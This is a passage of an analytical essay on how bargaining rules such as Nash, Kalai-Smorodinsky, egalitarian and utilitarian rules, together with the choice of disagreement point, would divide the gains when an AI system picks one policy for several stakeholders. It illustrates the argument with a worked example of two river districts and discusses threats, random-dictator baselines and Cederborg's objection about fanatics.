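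Dalrymple's safety limits already resemble norms of this kind. The disagreement is about how to choose among the options those limits allow. Drinking water may come first under both B and D, and a good operator could run either, so the standards don't determine whether the upstream or the downstream district gets the extra point. A defender of preferences can fairly say that the districts' wishes should matter in such a choice.

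Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want all relevant stakeholders to negotiate and agree on the standards. That makes the elicitors' task easier, since the farmer can judge a rule about drinking water without rating every possible summer. But if the stakeholders actually agree to the rule, its authority comes from their agreement. If a system only calculates which rule they would agree to, it needs to know how they weigh their own interests against other people's, which is at least as hard to find out as how much they mind a low river.

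## Bargaining solutions and how they divide the gains

Even when given the exact value of every policy to every stakeholder, the solver still has to choose a policy. The third premise of the argument for computed bargains is that the chosen policy benefits each party and divides the gains fairly. Benefit is measured against what would happen without a deal. The fairness of the division depends on the rule the solver applies, and the standard rules can give very different answers to the same problem.

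### The problem in numbers

The mathematician John Nash gave the standard formulation of a bargaining problem in 1950. It consists of the utilities that the parties can achieve together and a disagreement point, which is what they get if they fail to agree. The formulation leaves out everything else about the parties, such as their past contributions or promises to each other.

Suppose that the two river districts can choose among three new plans. Each district counts its utility from no deployment, so the disagreement point is (0, 0):

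| | Upstream district | Downstream district |
|---|---|---|
| No deployment | 0 | 0 |
| Downstream plan | 0 | 40 |
| Shared plan | 60 | 30 |
| Upstream plan | 100 | 0 |

The solver can also choose a plan by lottery. A coin toss between the upstream plan and the downstream plan gives the upstream district an expected utility of 50 and the downstream district 20. If every lottery is available, the achievable utilities fill the region with corners (0, 0), (0, 40), (60, 30) and (100, 0). This region is closed, meaning it includes its edges, and convex, meaning it includes every point on a straight line between any two of its points. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) explains that theorists usually assume both properties to ensure that Nash's rule picks exactly one point.

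The Pareto-optimal outcomes lie on the outer edge, which runs from (0, 40) through (60, 30) to (100, 0). Let u₁ and u₂ be the two utilities, d₁ and d₂ the disagreement utilities, and m₁ and m₂ the most that each party could get without leaving the other worse off than no deal. Four well-known rules then choose as follows:

| Rule | What it selects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | The largest u₁ + u₂ | (100, 0) |
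| Nash (1950) | The largest (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂) | (60, 30) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky (1975) | The highest point where (u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂) | (65.2, 26.1) |
| Egalitarian | The highest point where u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂ | (34.3, 34.3) |

The shared plan scores 60 × 30 = 1,800 under Nash's rule, and no lottery scores higher. Any move away from it reduces one district's gain by a larger percentage than it raises the other's. Switching to the upstream plan, for instance, would raise the upstream district's gain by 67% but reduce the downstream district's to zero.

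The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both districts the same fraction of the most they could gain, 65.2% of 100 and 65.2% of 40. It does this with a lottery that selects the shared plan with 87% probability and the upstream plan with 13%. The egalitarian rule equalises the gains, using a lottery with a 57% chance of the shared plan and a 43% chance of the downstream plan. The utilitarian sum does not depend on the disagreement point, so it does not guarantee the downstream district a share.

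### The moral claims behind the axioms

Nash's case for multiplying gains rests on four axioms, conditions that he thought a reasonable solution should meet:

1. Pareto optimality: the rule picks a Pareto-optimal outcome. It is wrong to waste gains that somebody could have had.
2. Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties gain equally. Nobody gets more for being who they are.
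3. Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of one party's utility doesn't change the chosen policy. The division can't depend on whether one party cares more than the other.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the chosen one remains, it stays the choice. Options that the rule passed over give nobody a claim.

The river example shows why the product is the only rule that satisfies all four. Scale invariance allows us to divide the upstream district's utilities by 60 and the downstream district's by 30, which makes the shared plan worth (1, 1). The upstream plan is then worth about (1.67, 0) and the downstream plan (0, 1.33), and no achievable point has utilities that add up to more than 2. Consider a larger problem that contains every pair of non-negative utilities adding up to at most 2. This problem is symmetric, so by symmetry and Pareto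 optimality its solution is (1, 1). The real problem has fewer options but still includes (1, 1), so by independence its solution is also (1, 1), which is the shared plan.

The proof relies on options that don't exist, such as a plan worth 120 to the upstream district, so people who think a party's claim depends on what it could really have had will object to the last step. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the independence axiom for a related reason. Suppose engineers improve the upstream plan so that it is worth 20 to the downstream district instead of 0. For any given gain to the upstream district, the downstream district can now get at least as much as before. Yet Nash's product is now largest at (90, 22.5), so the downstream district drops from 30 to 22.5 because of an improvement made for its benefit. Kalai and Smorodinsky's monotonicity axiom requires that nobody lose when the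 options improve in their favour. Under their rule, both districts gain from the new plan, which gives them about (69.2, 27.7).

A drawback of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is that options it doesn't use can change the result. If the original downstream plan fails the safety check, the solution moves from (65.2, 26.1) to about (71.4, 21.4), although its lottery never included that plan. The best outcome available to the downstream district falls from 40 to 30, so the solution gives it less. Training supplies the candidate policies in the OAA, so under this rule each district would want the pool to include plans that are extremely good for itself, even ones the solver will never select.

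| | Scale invariance | Independence | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Yes | No | Yes |
| Egalitarian | No | Yes | Yes |
| Utilitarian sum | No | Yes | No |

The egalitarian rule, which Kalai set out in 1977, satisfies independence and monotonicity but not scale invariance. It rests on the moral view that parties who cooperate should gain equally, which makes sense only if a point for one district is worth the same as a point for the other. The utilitarian sum relies on the same assumption, but it is based only on the total gain, however unequally the parties share it.

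The best-known argument for sums is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that AI researchers often appeal to it. If every person and the AI system rank lotteries by expected utility, and the system prefers one lottery to another whenever everyone does, then the system must maximise a weighted sum of the people's utilities. But the theorem doesn't specify the weights, and in the river case the choice of plan depends on them. The shared plan has the largest sum if a downstream point counts for between 1.33 and 6 upstream points. Below 1.33 the upstream plan has the largest sum, and above 6 the downstream plan does.

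### Doubling one party's units

Suppose the downstream district reports its utilities in units half the size, so its numbers double. The shared plan is now worth (60, 60) and the downstream plan (0, 80). Nash's product is still largest for the shared plan, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule still selects the same lottery. The utilitarian rule switches from the upstream plan, which totals 100, to the shared plan, which now totals 120. The egalitarian rule also switches to the shared plan, since it now gives both districts 60.

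An elicitor that measures a person's utility through gambles learns how she compares outcomes with each other, but the unit is arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) makes the same point about learning from behaviour. Doubling somebody's rewards leaves her best policy unchanged, so watching her follow it can't reveal which scale is right. The paper concludes that rules which don't depend on the scale are strongly preferable, and notes that economists and moral philosophers have long doubted whether anyone can compare utilities between people.

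(Nash's rule ignores the zero point only because it subtracts the disagreement utility first. Some AI research multiplies the raw utilities instead. If all the downstream district's outcomes, including no deployment, were 100 points higher, that method would choose the upstream plan, since 100 × 100 is more than 60 × 130.)

The doubled numbers could also mean that people have discovered the water matters twice as much to the district as they had thought, not that the district switched units. A fair rule arguably should respond to that discovery, but the solver can't distinguish the two cases because the numbers are the same in both.

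One solution is to score outcomes for each stakeholder from 0 for their worst to 100 for their best, then add the scores. In the river case this selects the shared plan. This method assumes that the distance from worst to best is equally important for everyone. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that this problem is general, because each of the most widely studied ways to aggregate expected-utility preferences amounts to adding up utilities in some common unit, and the methods differ only in which unit they implicitly use.

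Even the details of rescaling can affect the result. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a way to average stakeholders' priorities into one objective for allocating hearts, and notes that averaging requires a common normalisation. In a simplified case, one stakeholder cares only about survival, and another cares equally about survival and waiting time. The averaged objective counts survival 2.4 times as much as waiting time if the squares of each person's weights have to add up to 1, and three times as much if the weights themselves have to add up to 1. That choice would move some patients up or down the list.

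### What happens to need

Nash's rule avoids these comparisons, so it can't account for one party needing the water more. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which relates game theory to reinforcement learning, gives an example of this limitation. Two parties divide one unit of a good. One values a share x at x, so every bit is worth the same to it. The other values a share z at √z, so the first bits are worth far more to it than the last.

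Suppose that the good is water, and that the second party is a poor village whose first litres are for drinking. The village's share depends on the rule, and on whether anyone counts its utility as more important:

| Village's share of the water | Utilities as stated | Village's utility counted three times |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 33% | 33% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 38% | 38% |
| Utilitarian sum | 25% | 100% |
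| Egalitarian | 38% | 9% |

Under Nash's rule, the village gets only a third because a small share already gives it much of the utility it could get. It would still get a third if everyone, including the other party, agreed that its need was a thousand times greater.

Comparing utilities doesn't necessarily help the needy, however. Under the egalitarian rule, the village's share falls to 9% when its utility counts for more, since it then needs less water to gain as much as its neighbour. This rule equalises gains, so it can leave a poor party poor. A rule that equalised how well off people end up would favour the village, but it would require comparing levels of well-being as well as changes in it.

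How strongly a party prefers some of its wishes to others still counts. If the downstream district cares most about August and the upstream district about June, Nash's rule tends to give each the month it cares about. A defender could also address need before the bargaining starts, by including enough drinking water for everyone in the safety limits. That seems the best place for it, but whoever writes the limits then has to compare people's needs.

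### Why choose Nash?

*A list of core AI safety problems* gives one reason for choosing Nash bargaining (measured from a random dictator policy instead of from no deployment): that it "balances fairness and Pareto-optimality". With two parties this hardly sets it apart, because the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is Pareto-optimal as well. The reason is better when there are more parties. Suppose that one plan gives parties 1 and 3 a gain of 1 each, and another gives parties 2 and 3 a gain of 1 each. A coin toss between them gives the three parties expected gains of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Making the gains equal, whether as amounts or as fractions of each party's best, would require throwing away half of party 3's gain, which helps nobody. Nash's product selects the coin toss. (One can repair the equalising rules by helping the worst-off party as much as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on.)

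Nash's rule also suits the information available in the OAA, because the elicitors can measure each party's utilities without a common unit. The independence axiom means that nobody gains by adding plans to the pool that the solver won't choose.

Another defence of the Nash solution is that it approximates the result of real bargaining. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein analysed two parties who take turns proposing how to divide something that loses value with every delay. If each round of delay destroys 10% of the value, the first proposer gets about 52.6%, and if it destroys 1%, about 50.3%. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains that the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the parties become more patient. This appears to support the fourth premise, since it suggests that rational parties would agree to what the solver picks. But in the same model, the more patient party gets a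 larger share. A farmer whose tomatoes are dying can't wait for another round, and a real negotiator could take advantage of that. The symmetric Nash solution ignores this advantage, so it is fairer than a real negotiation might be but a worse prediction of what the parties would agree to.

Dalrymple's wish to accept differing models from all stakeholders causes a further problem. Suppose that the upstream district is 90% sure that the next decade will be wet, while the downstream district is 90% sure that it will be dry. A new policy adopts the upstream plan if the decade is wet and the downstream plan if it is dry. By their own forecasts, the districts expect gains of 90 and 36, so both prefer the new policy to the shared plan. Yet they can't both do at least as well as under the shared plan on any single forecast, because the upstream district needs the chance of a wet decade to be 60%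 or more and the downstream district needs it to be 25% or less. The solver would recommend a bet and record it as a gain for everyone. It could avoid this by using one common forecast, but a party that rejects the forecast could also reject the utilities that the solver calculates for that party.

### Drawing a policy by lot

If the shared plan failed the safety check, Nash's rule would select a coin toss between the upstream plan and the downstream plan. Maximizing a weighted sum never requires a lottery, since a mixture of two plans can't score higher than the better of them. Anyone who thinks a coin toss is fairer than giving the upstream district its plan therefore has a reason to reject Harsanyi's theorem, or at least its assumption that the system should rank lotteries by expected utility.

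The lottery must be impossible to rig, which is presumably why Dalrymple's 2022 post proposes public randomness from drand. For the Kalai-Smorodinsky lottery, the operator could publish the plans and their odds, then name a future drand number that will decide between them. If that number, as a fraction between 0 and 1, is below 0.87, the shared plan is chosen; otherwise, the upstream plan is. Anyone can check that the operator followed the draw, but checking the odds is much harder because they depend on the utilities and the world model.

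*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a way for a language model to write a joint statement for people who disagree. The method chooses among possible statements with a lottery that maximises the product of people's expected utilities. This lottery is in the ex-ante core, a standard of fairness that applies before the draw. Roughly, no group could do better for all its members by controlling only its proportional share of the probability. With two districts, each must expect at least half of what its favourite plan would give it, so the upstream district must expect at least 50 and the downstream district at least 20. The shared plan meets this standard, but the egalitarian lottery doesn't, because the upstream district expects only 34.3.

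The guarantee covers expected outcomes, so a party can still end up with nothing. A district that agreed to the lottery would have to accept that result, since lotteries could never settle anything if losers could demand another draw. This assumes that the district knew the odds and what it could lose, and that the result is one people can validly agree to. A district probably couldn't validly agree to risk its residents' drinking water, for example, so the safety limits should exclude such results before the draw.

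Getting that agreement is harder in the OAA, because the stakeholders review a policy only after the solver has selected it. Suppose the draw has happened by then and either district can block the result. The downstream district will accept the shared plan but reject the upstream plan, which gives it nothing. If the solver keeps drawing until a plan passes, the upstream district gets 60 for certain, less than the 65.2 that the rule gave it. The stakeholders could avoid this by voting on the lottery before the draw, in which case a district that voted yes would have consented to the risk.

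Short terms would also reduce the stakes. With weekly draws, the upstream plan would run for about seven weeks in a typical year, and both districts would get close to their expected values. Weekly draws work for pumping schedules but not for deciding where to put a dam, which can't be moved every week.

### Research on choosing one policy for many people

Alamdari and colleagues work on a problem very close to the bargaining solver's. Several people share one model of the world but have different reward functions, and an algorithm has to choose a single policy for all of them. Because the scale of each person's rewards is unknown, Alamdari and colleagues adapt voting methods, which use only people's rankings. There are far too many policies to rank one by one, so Alamdari and colleagues represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The set of all policies then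 forms a many-sided solid. A policy's score for a person is the share of the solid's volume made up of policies she likes no better than that one.

A max-quantile rule looks for the policy whose lowest score from any person is as high as possible. Some policy is guaranteed to score at least 1/e, or about 37%, with everyone, however much people disagree. A version of the Borda count, a voting method that gives options points for their rank, maximises the sum of the scores instead. Some other voting rules are much harder to compute. Even finding a policy that comes close to being the favourite of as many people as possible is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in all cases.

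They tested the rules in a simulation where an inspector can check at most one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, each of five people cares about a different warehouse, and the size of their penalties for an incident varies at random. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini index, where 0 means that everyone does equally well:

| Rule | Gini index |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 0.44 |
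| Egalitarian | 0.29 |
| Borda | 0.023 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 |

The utilitarian sum achieved the highest total by almost ignoring one person. This is good evidence that arbitrary scales can distort the result. But the index uses results rescaled so that each person's worst policy scores 0 and her best scores 1, which favours rules that ignore the original scales. If one person's penalties were larger because an incident at her warehouse would poison a town, an unequal outcome could be right.

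The scores also depend on how the modellers describe the available actions. If there are only two actions and two people each want a different one, the max-quantile rule gives each action half the time. If the modellers list the first action twice, under slightly different names, policies that favour it make up more of the solid, and the rule gives that action about 71% of the time. Whoever writes the world model can therefore affect the bargain without changing anyone's preferences.

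Adding a near-copy of one option can change which option wins a vote. Voting theorists call this the problem of clones, and it affects language models too. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on training models from human comparisons of their answers. Under idealised conditions, the standard method ranks answers by their Borda scores, where an answer gets a point each time a person ranks it above another answer. This favours broadly acceptable answers over those that some people love and others hate, so developers who use the method have adopted a rule for settling disagreements, whether or not they meant to. Suppose three people prefer answer X to answer Y and two prefer Y to X, so X wins. If we add a slightly worse copy of Y, which everyone ranks just below Y, then Y wins by seven points to six, although nobody has changed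 their mind about X and Y.

*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) treats groups affected by a prediction model as bargaining parties, and argues that different fairness methods in machine learning implicitly apply different bargaining solutions. Its own method corresponds to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In its 2024 call for proposals, ARIA asked for practical ways to compute bargaining solutions, for example by exploring the Pareto-optimal policies and finding, in a reasonable number of steps, the one that a bargaining rule selects.

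*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) measures fairness by each party's decision share, meaning how often the system chooses that party's favourite option. In the river case, equal shares mean a coin toss between the upstream plan and the downstream plan, worth (50, 20). Nash's rule picks the shared plan, which is neither district's favourite, so both have a decision share of zero. Both districts do better under the shared plan, so they would prefer Nash's rule if they cared only about results. But a party that wants its own choice to count some of the time has a reason to object to the rule.

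### Choosing the rule

Since all four answers in the river example lie on the outer edge, the districts rank them in opposite orders. The upstream district does best under the utilitarian sum, followed by Kalai-Smorodinsky, Nash and the egalitarian rule. Using the solver to bargain over these four answers would not settle the disagreement, because the solver would already need a rule, and each rule gives a different result. The utilitarian sum, Nash and the egalitarian rule each select their own original answer, while Kalai-Smorodinsky produces a new one, about (68.6, 23.5).

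The choice of bargaining solution is therefore political. When the egalitarian rule replaces Nash's, the upstream district loses 25.7 points and the downstream district gains 4.3. An engineer who makes that change in a line of code decides who gets what, much as a legislature does when it sets a tax. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, makes a similar point about voting. Different rules can produce different winners from the same votes, so the choice of method "is itself a value judgment". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls disagreement about how AI systems should behave fundamentally unsolvable, but says there are accepted ways to manage it, such as voting.

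Parties that disagree may still be able to limit the damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, studies safe Pareto improvements, which change how parties bargain so that all of them do better whatever their original strategies were, without requiring them to agree on what is fair. For instance, if two AI negotiators insist on incompatible rules, their owners might arrange for the clash to end in a stalemate that does little harm instead of in sabotage. This arrangement wouldn't settle how the districts divide the water.

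A defender of the solver can reply that the parties don't need to agree on a whole rule, because a few shared axioms narrow the choice considerably. Halpern and colleagues count it as an advantage of the axiomatic approach that it exposes moral assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden in the training method. If both districts accept Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, they can reject the utilitarian sum and the egalitarian rule. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions differ by only 5.2 points for the upstream district and 3.9 for the downstream one. The districts might well choose between them by asking whether unused options should affect the outcome.

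This is a good reply when the parties accept the axioms. But scale invariance, the axiom that rules out most of the other solutions, also prevents the calculation from taking need into account. A poor village has a good reason to reject it, as does anyone who thinks the village should get more than a third of the water. The parties can also work out what they would lose under each axiom, and they may find it easier to agree before they know. The rule has their support if they agree to the axioms, but if the designers choose the axioms for them, the third premise means only that the division is fair by the designers' standard.

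## What happens without a deal: the disagreement point

Nash's rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and the egalitarian rule all measure gains from the disagreement point, so two districts that agree on a rule can still disagree about which point to use. So far, both river districts have used no deployment, worth 0 to each. Now the upstream district finds a site where it could build a reservoir without help. The reservoir would be worth 50 to the upstream district and would not affect the downstream one, so the disagreement point moves to (50, 0).

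The available plans are the same as before, but Nash's rule now maximises (u₁ − 50)(75 − 0.75u₁) along the edge between the shared plan and the upstream plan. The maximum is at (75, 18.75). The downstream district loses more than a third of its 30 points because the upstream district needs the deal less.

Dalrymple proposes another starting point, the random dictator. If a coin toss decides which district chooses for both, the upstream district will pick the plan worth (100, 0) and the downstream district will pick the plan worth (0, 40), so the expected result is (50, 20).

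| Rule | No deployment (0, 0) | Reservoir (50, 0) | Random dictator (50, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (60, 30) | (75, 18.8) | (61.7, 28.8) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (65.2, 26.1) | (77.1, 17.2) | (64, 27) |
| Egalitarian | (34.3, 34.3) | (71.4, 21.4) | (60, 30) |

Once the reservoir counts, the downstream district does better with no deployment than under any of these rules. In this example, it should worry more about the fallback than about the choice of rule.

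Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give two reasons why the disagreement point is crucial. An agreement is a contender only if it leaves nobody below that point, and a party that stands to gain little from agreeing is in a stronger position. The paper applies bargaining theory to a person torn between several moral theories. Theories don't really negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if talks failed, and one has to pick a point that gives sensible results. The paper's candidates include the worst available outcome for each theory, the random dictator, and "doing nothing".

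The OAA is an in-between case. Nobody negotiates inside the solver, but something will certainly happen to the river if nobody deploys a plan.

### What counts as no deal

The disagreement point could be today's conditions. These are easy to measure, and using them resembles Dalrymple's guarantee that everyone keeps at least their previous standard of living. But conditions will change even without a deal. If the downstream district's wells are going to run dry in six years, a plan that leaves it slightly worse off than today could still help it a great deal. If the district is about to open a desalination plant, a plan that keeps it at today's level would leave it worse off than no deal. Using today's conditions also treats whatever people have now as theirs by right, including the delta village's 20 litres a day.

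A forecast of what would happen anyway is more realistic, and the stakeholders in Dalrymple's 2022 post get one before they vote. *A list of core AI safety problems* instead measures side effects against a status quo in which no powerful AI systems act, even if other laboratories are about to switch on their own.

For governments, the realistic alternative to a deal may be an AI race, which favours whoever is ahead. A country that expects to win the race sees it as a good fallback, while its rivals have a poor one, so the leader gets more from a deal even if it never races.

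"No superintelligence", the baseline that Dalrymple adopted in a later comment, protects people better. It requires that each person do at least as well as they would in a world that no superhuman AI system has transformed or endangered. But that world may not be achievable. Suppose that no superintelligence is worth 0 to everyone, a race is worth −50, and the only available policy is worth −5. Everyone would prefer the policy to the race, but the solver has to reject the policy because it is worth less than 0, which leaves everyone with the race.

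These candidates serve different purposes. A party deciding whether to sign needs to know what will happen if it refuses. Whether it has a legitimate complaint about the terms depends on what it was entitled to, which a forecast can't establish.

### A forecast of catastrophe

Suppose that a catastrophe would be worth −1,000 to each district, that any of the plans would prevent it, and that it has a 30% chance of happening if nobody deploys one. The disagreement point is now (−300, −300). Because the chance of dying without a deal is so large, almost any plan counts as an improvement. Even a plan that permanently dried out the downstream district's farms would leave that district better off if the district valued the plan at −250.

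Since the danger is equally bad for both districts, one might expect it to leave the division between them alone. Under Nash's rule it doesn't:

| Forecast risk without deployment | Upstream district | Downstream district |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 30 |
| 10% | 66.7 | 25 |
| 20% | 83.3 | 12.5 |
| 30% | 100 | 0 |

Nash's rule compares percentage changes in the parties' gains. At a 30% risk, moving from the shared plan to the upstream plan raises the upstream district's gain from 360 to 400 (11%) and cuts the downstream district's from 330 to 300 (9%). The rule therefore favors the upstream plan, although the downstream district gives up everything except its safety. If the pool also contained a plan worth 140 to the upstream district and −30 to the downstream one, a 40% risk forecast would lower the downstream district's payoff to −12.5.

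More generally, if party i's expected loss without a deal is Lᵢ, and Lᵢ is far larger than anything else at stake, Nash's rule approximately maximises the sum of uᵢ/Lᵢ. A party that dreads the catastrophe twice as much, relative to how much it cares about water, gets half the weight when the water is divided.

A team that built a moral parliament tool, software that divides a budget among ethical outlooks, implemented the Nash solution and found that the results depended heavily on the default. At first the default gave each outlook its own share of the budget to spend by its own standards. Each outlook usually rated this above any compromise, so there was nothing to bargain over. Replacing that default with a neutral zero produced compromises, but many outlooks rated them below having their own share.

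In an example from one member of the team, two outlooks value option A at 2 and 10 above the status quo, and option B at 4 and 6. The products are 20 and 24, so Nash's rule selects B. If the values are measured from the worst possible outcome instead, they become 10,002 and 12 for A, and 10,004 and 8 for B, and the rule selects A. The first outlook loses its preferred option because it cares about suffering everywhere, which makes the worst outcome terrible by its standards.

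This gives power to whoever makes the forecast. If the modellers raise their estimate of the risk from 10% to 30%, the downstream district loses all 25 of its points. Reviewers can compare a rainfall model with past rainfall, but they have no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened. The people who built the system will probably want to deploy it, and some of them may sincerely believe the risk is high, which is often why they built it. A laboratory in the coalition could also raise the actual risk by working more recklessly.

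Caution can make this worse, because engineers tend to plan for the worst forecast in the world model's range. Applying that forecast to the world without a deal makes deployment look better. One safeguard is to compare the policy and the fallback under the same forecast, and to require a gain under every forecast in the range, including optimistic ones in which nothing terrible would happen without a deal.

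Dalrymple would accept different models from different stakeholders, which creates another problem. If only the downstream district believes there is a 20% risk, the disagreement point is (0, −200) and Nash's rule gives that district nothing. If only the upstream district believes it, the point is (−200, 0) and the downstream district gets 36.7. Each district does better if the solver treats that district as unworried, so each has a reason to play down a danger it takes seriously.

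### Threats

The upstream district could also worsen its neighbour's fallback on purpose. Suppose it announces that it will shut its sluice gates if there is no deal. It would then lose 5 points and the downstream district would lose 40. With the disagreement point at (−5, −40), Nash's rule selects about (74.2, 19.4). The upstream district gains 14 points from the threat without having to carry it out.

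A mild threat wouldn't have worked, because the shared plan is at a corner of the region and the solution stays there until the fallback moves quite far. Beyond that, the upstream district gains two thirds of a point for each point it takes off its neighbour's fallback and loses half a point for each point it takes off its own. It therefore gains from threats that would hurt both sides about equally.

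In John Nash's 1953 theory, each party first chooses a threat, knowing that the threats will fix the disagreement point and that the bargaining solution will follow from it. The parties must be bound to carry out their threats if they fail to agree, since nobody would believe the threats otherwise. This theory describes how hard-headed parties would settle better than Nash's 1950 theory, which takes the disagreement point as given, but that does not establish that a designer should reproduce it in a solver.

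Binding themselves to a threat is hard for people, but it may be easier for AI systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that could each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If each does so before it can verify what the other has done, they are stuck with incompatible demands. The group also studies safe Pareto improvements, such as surrogate goals. A party with a surrogate goal comes to care about something harmless, so that others threaten that instead of what it really values, and carrying out the threat does less damage. These methods are meant to preserve the parties' bargaining power, so the downstream district would suffer less if the talks failed but would still have to give up as much water as before.

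John Rawls objected to bargaining theories of justice because their outcomes depend on how each party would fare without a deal. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite had imagined Luke, who plays the piano, and Matthew, who plays the trumpet, living in neighbouring flats with thin walls. They have to divide up the evenings. If both play at once, Luke suffers more than Matthew, who prefers the din to silence. Braithwaite's solution therefore gives Matthew more evenings. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls replies that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice, and that Braithwaite's solution lacks a morally acceptable starting point.

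David Gauthier agrees with Rawls that threats shouldn't count, even though his bargainers care only about their own interests. He adapts a proviso from Locke that forbids people from improving their own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's. Anything they gained that way must be excluded from their starting position. The upstream district may count its reservoir, which harms nobody, but not the closed gates.

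Gauthier also has a practical argument for this. In his story, masters pay for whips and guards to keep their slaves working. A young master proposes a deal in which the slaves go on serving voluntarily and the masters stop paying for force. Everybody gains compared with forced slavery, but once the guards have gone, the former slaves have no reason to keep their side of the deal.

Applying the proviso requires some history as well as a forecast. Suppose pollution from upstream factories has lowered the downstream district's payoff by 30 points, and the factories could have stopped it at almost no loss to themselves. Without this harm, the disagreement point would be (0, 30), and Nash's rule would select (30, 35) rather than (60, 30). So "no deployment" may already include a wrong, and the parties are likely to disagree about how far back to look for such wrongs.

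Applied to AI, the proviso supports something like Dalrymple's "no superintelligence" baseline. A laboratory whose racing exposes everyone to a 30% risk of death can't then present its promise to stop as a benefit to them. But if the danger comes from somebody outside the deal, protection from it is a real benefit.

### Accepting for lack of anything better

If the fallback is bad enough, every party would surely accept the chosen policy, as the fourth premise requires. But accepting a policy for that reason doesn't give anyone the right to impose it, just as handing a wallet to an armed robber doesn't give the robber a right to it.

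A bad fallback doesn't always make acceptance involuntary. A patient who will die without an operation has no acceptable alternative, but her consent to it is still valid. The surgeon, unlike the robber, didn't create the danger and isn't threatening to make it worse. If he also demanded her house, she might agree, but most people would say he had exploited her, and a court might refuse to enforce the agreement.

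A policy that ends the risk of catastrophe can resemble both the operation and the house. When the downstream district accepts (100, 0) to avoid a 30% chance of disaster, its acceptance is good evidence that it wants protection, but no evidence that it thinks its neighbour should get all the water. To learn how it thinks the water should be divided, one would have to ask which of the plans that prevent the disaster it would choose. If all the plans prevent it, the risk shouldn't affect how the districts divide the water.

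(If the upstream district is itself creating the risk, the case is closer to robbery, and acceptance doesn't give it a right to anything.)

### The random dictator

Dalrymple's random dictator is attractive as a disagreement point because nobody can improve it by closing gates or joining a race. It depends only on what each party would choose if it had the choice, and it gives each party an equal chance to choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the Nash bargaining solution is the same lottery when there are only two options, each party prefers a different one, and the disagreement point consists of each party's worst outcome.

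The odds of the draw still have to be chosen. If the upstream district gets a 60% chance, matching its share of the population, the disagreement point becomes (60, 16) and the symmetric Nash rule selects about (69.3, 23).

Thomas Cederborg, who studies what goals a very powerful AI system should have, raised a more serious objection in a comment on Dalrymple's list. Some people believe that heretics deserve eternal torture, and a few of these fanatics regard everyone else as a heretic. Given a turn as dictator, they would have the AI hurt everyone else as much as it could, and a clever AI could find very effective ways to do so. Other people would agree to nearly anything the fanatics asked to avoid even a small chance of this.

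Cederborg had made the same argument in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, about a version of coherent extrapolated volition in which delegates for every person negotiate from a random-dictator baseline. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who originated coherent extrapolated volition, conceded the point in a note that a commenter quotes under the post. He supposes that 1% of people would prefer to create hell for everybody else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1, an ordinary person's expected value from the draw is at most

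0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

A future in which that person gets nothing is worth 0, which is better, so the 1% can demand everything in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky called this a "more-than-sufficient reason not to start from random-dictator as a negotiation baseline".

Another commenter replied that true fanatics are rare, and guessed that nobody would favour eternal torture after thinking it through. Rarity does reduce their leverage. If one person in a thousand is a fanatic, the draw is worth about 0.9 to everyone else, so the fanatics can demand at most a tenth of the future. But that is still a hundred times their share of the population, and hell could be much more than 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Cederborg answered that, whatever the population, the procedure gives the most extra influence to whoever is most determined to hurt others.

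Even a slight preference for harming another party can greatly change the bargain. Suppose the upstream district has a version of its plan that also poisons the downstream wells, and that this version is worth 101 to it instead of 100, and −200 to the downstream district. The random dictator point moves from (50, 20) to (50.5, −80), and the outcome under Nash's rule moves from (61.7, 28.8) to (100, 0). The downstream district's payoff falls to zero because the upstream district might choose to poison the wells, even though it would gain only 1 by doing so.

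Extortion can also divide the victims. In one of Cederborg's variants, half of the heretics are willing to convert. The fanatics offer to spare them if they convert and vote for a plan to torture the rest. Otherwise the fanatics will vote to torture everyone, so the willing half accepts.

### Dalrymple's reply and the two fanatics

Dalrymple answered that Cederborg had misunderstood the proposal. He wrote that the random dictator dictates only "which Pareto improvement is chosen", measured against a world with no superintelligence. Hurting heretics makes them worse off than in that world, so no dictator may choose it.

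This separates two things that the standard theory combines. No superintelligence is the Pareto baseline, which decides what is allowed. The random dictator is the disagreement point, from which the solver measures gains when it picks one of the allowed policies. In the river case the poisoned version is now off the table, and the disagreement point is (50, 20) again. This is a good answer to the original objection. (It works only if every policy that the lottery might select has to pass the test. If the solver looks only at expected utility, a heretic with a 99% chance of gaining 50 points and a 1% chance of losing 1,000 comes out 39.5 points ahead, and the lottery passes.)

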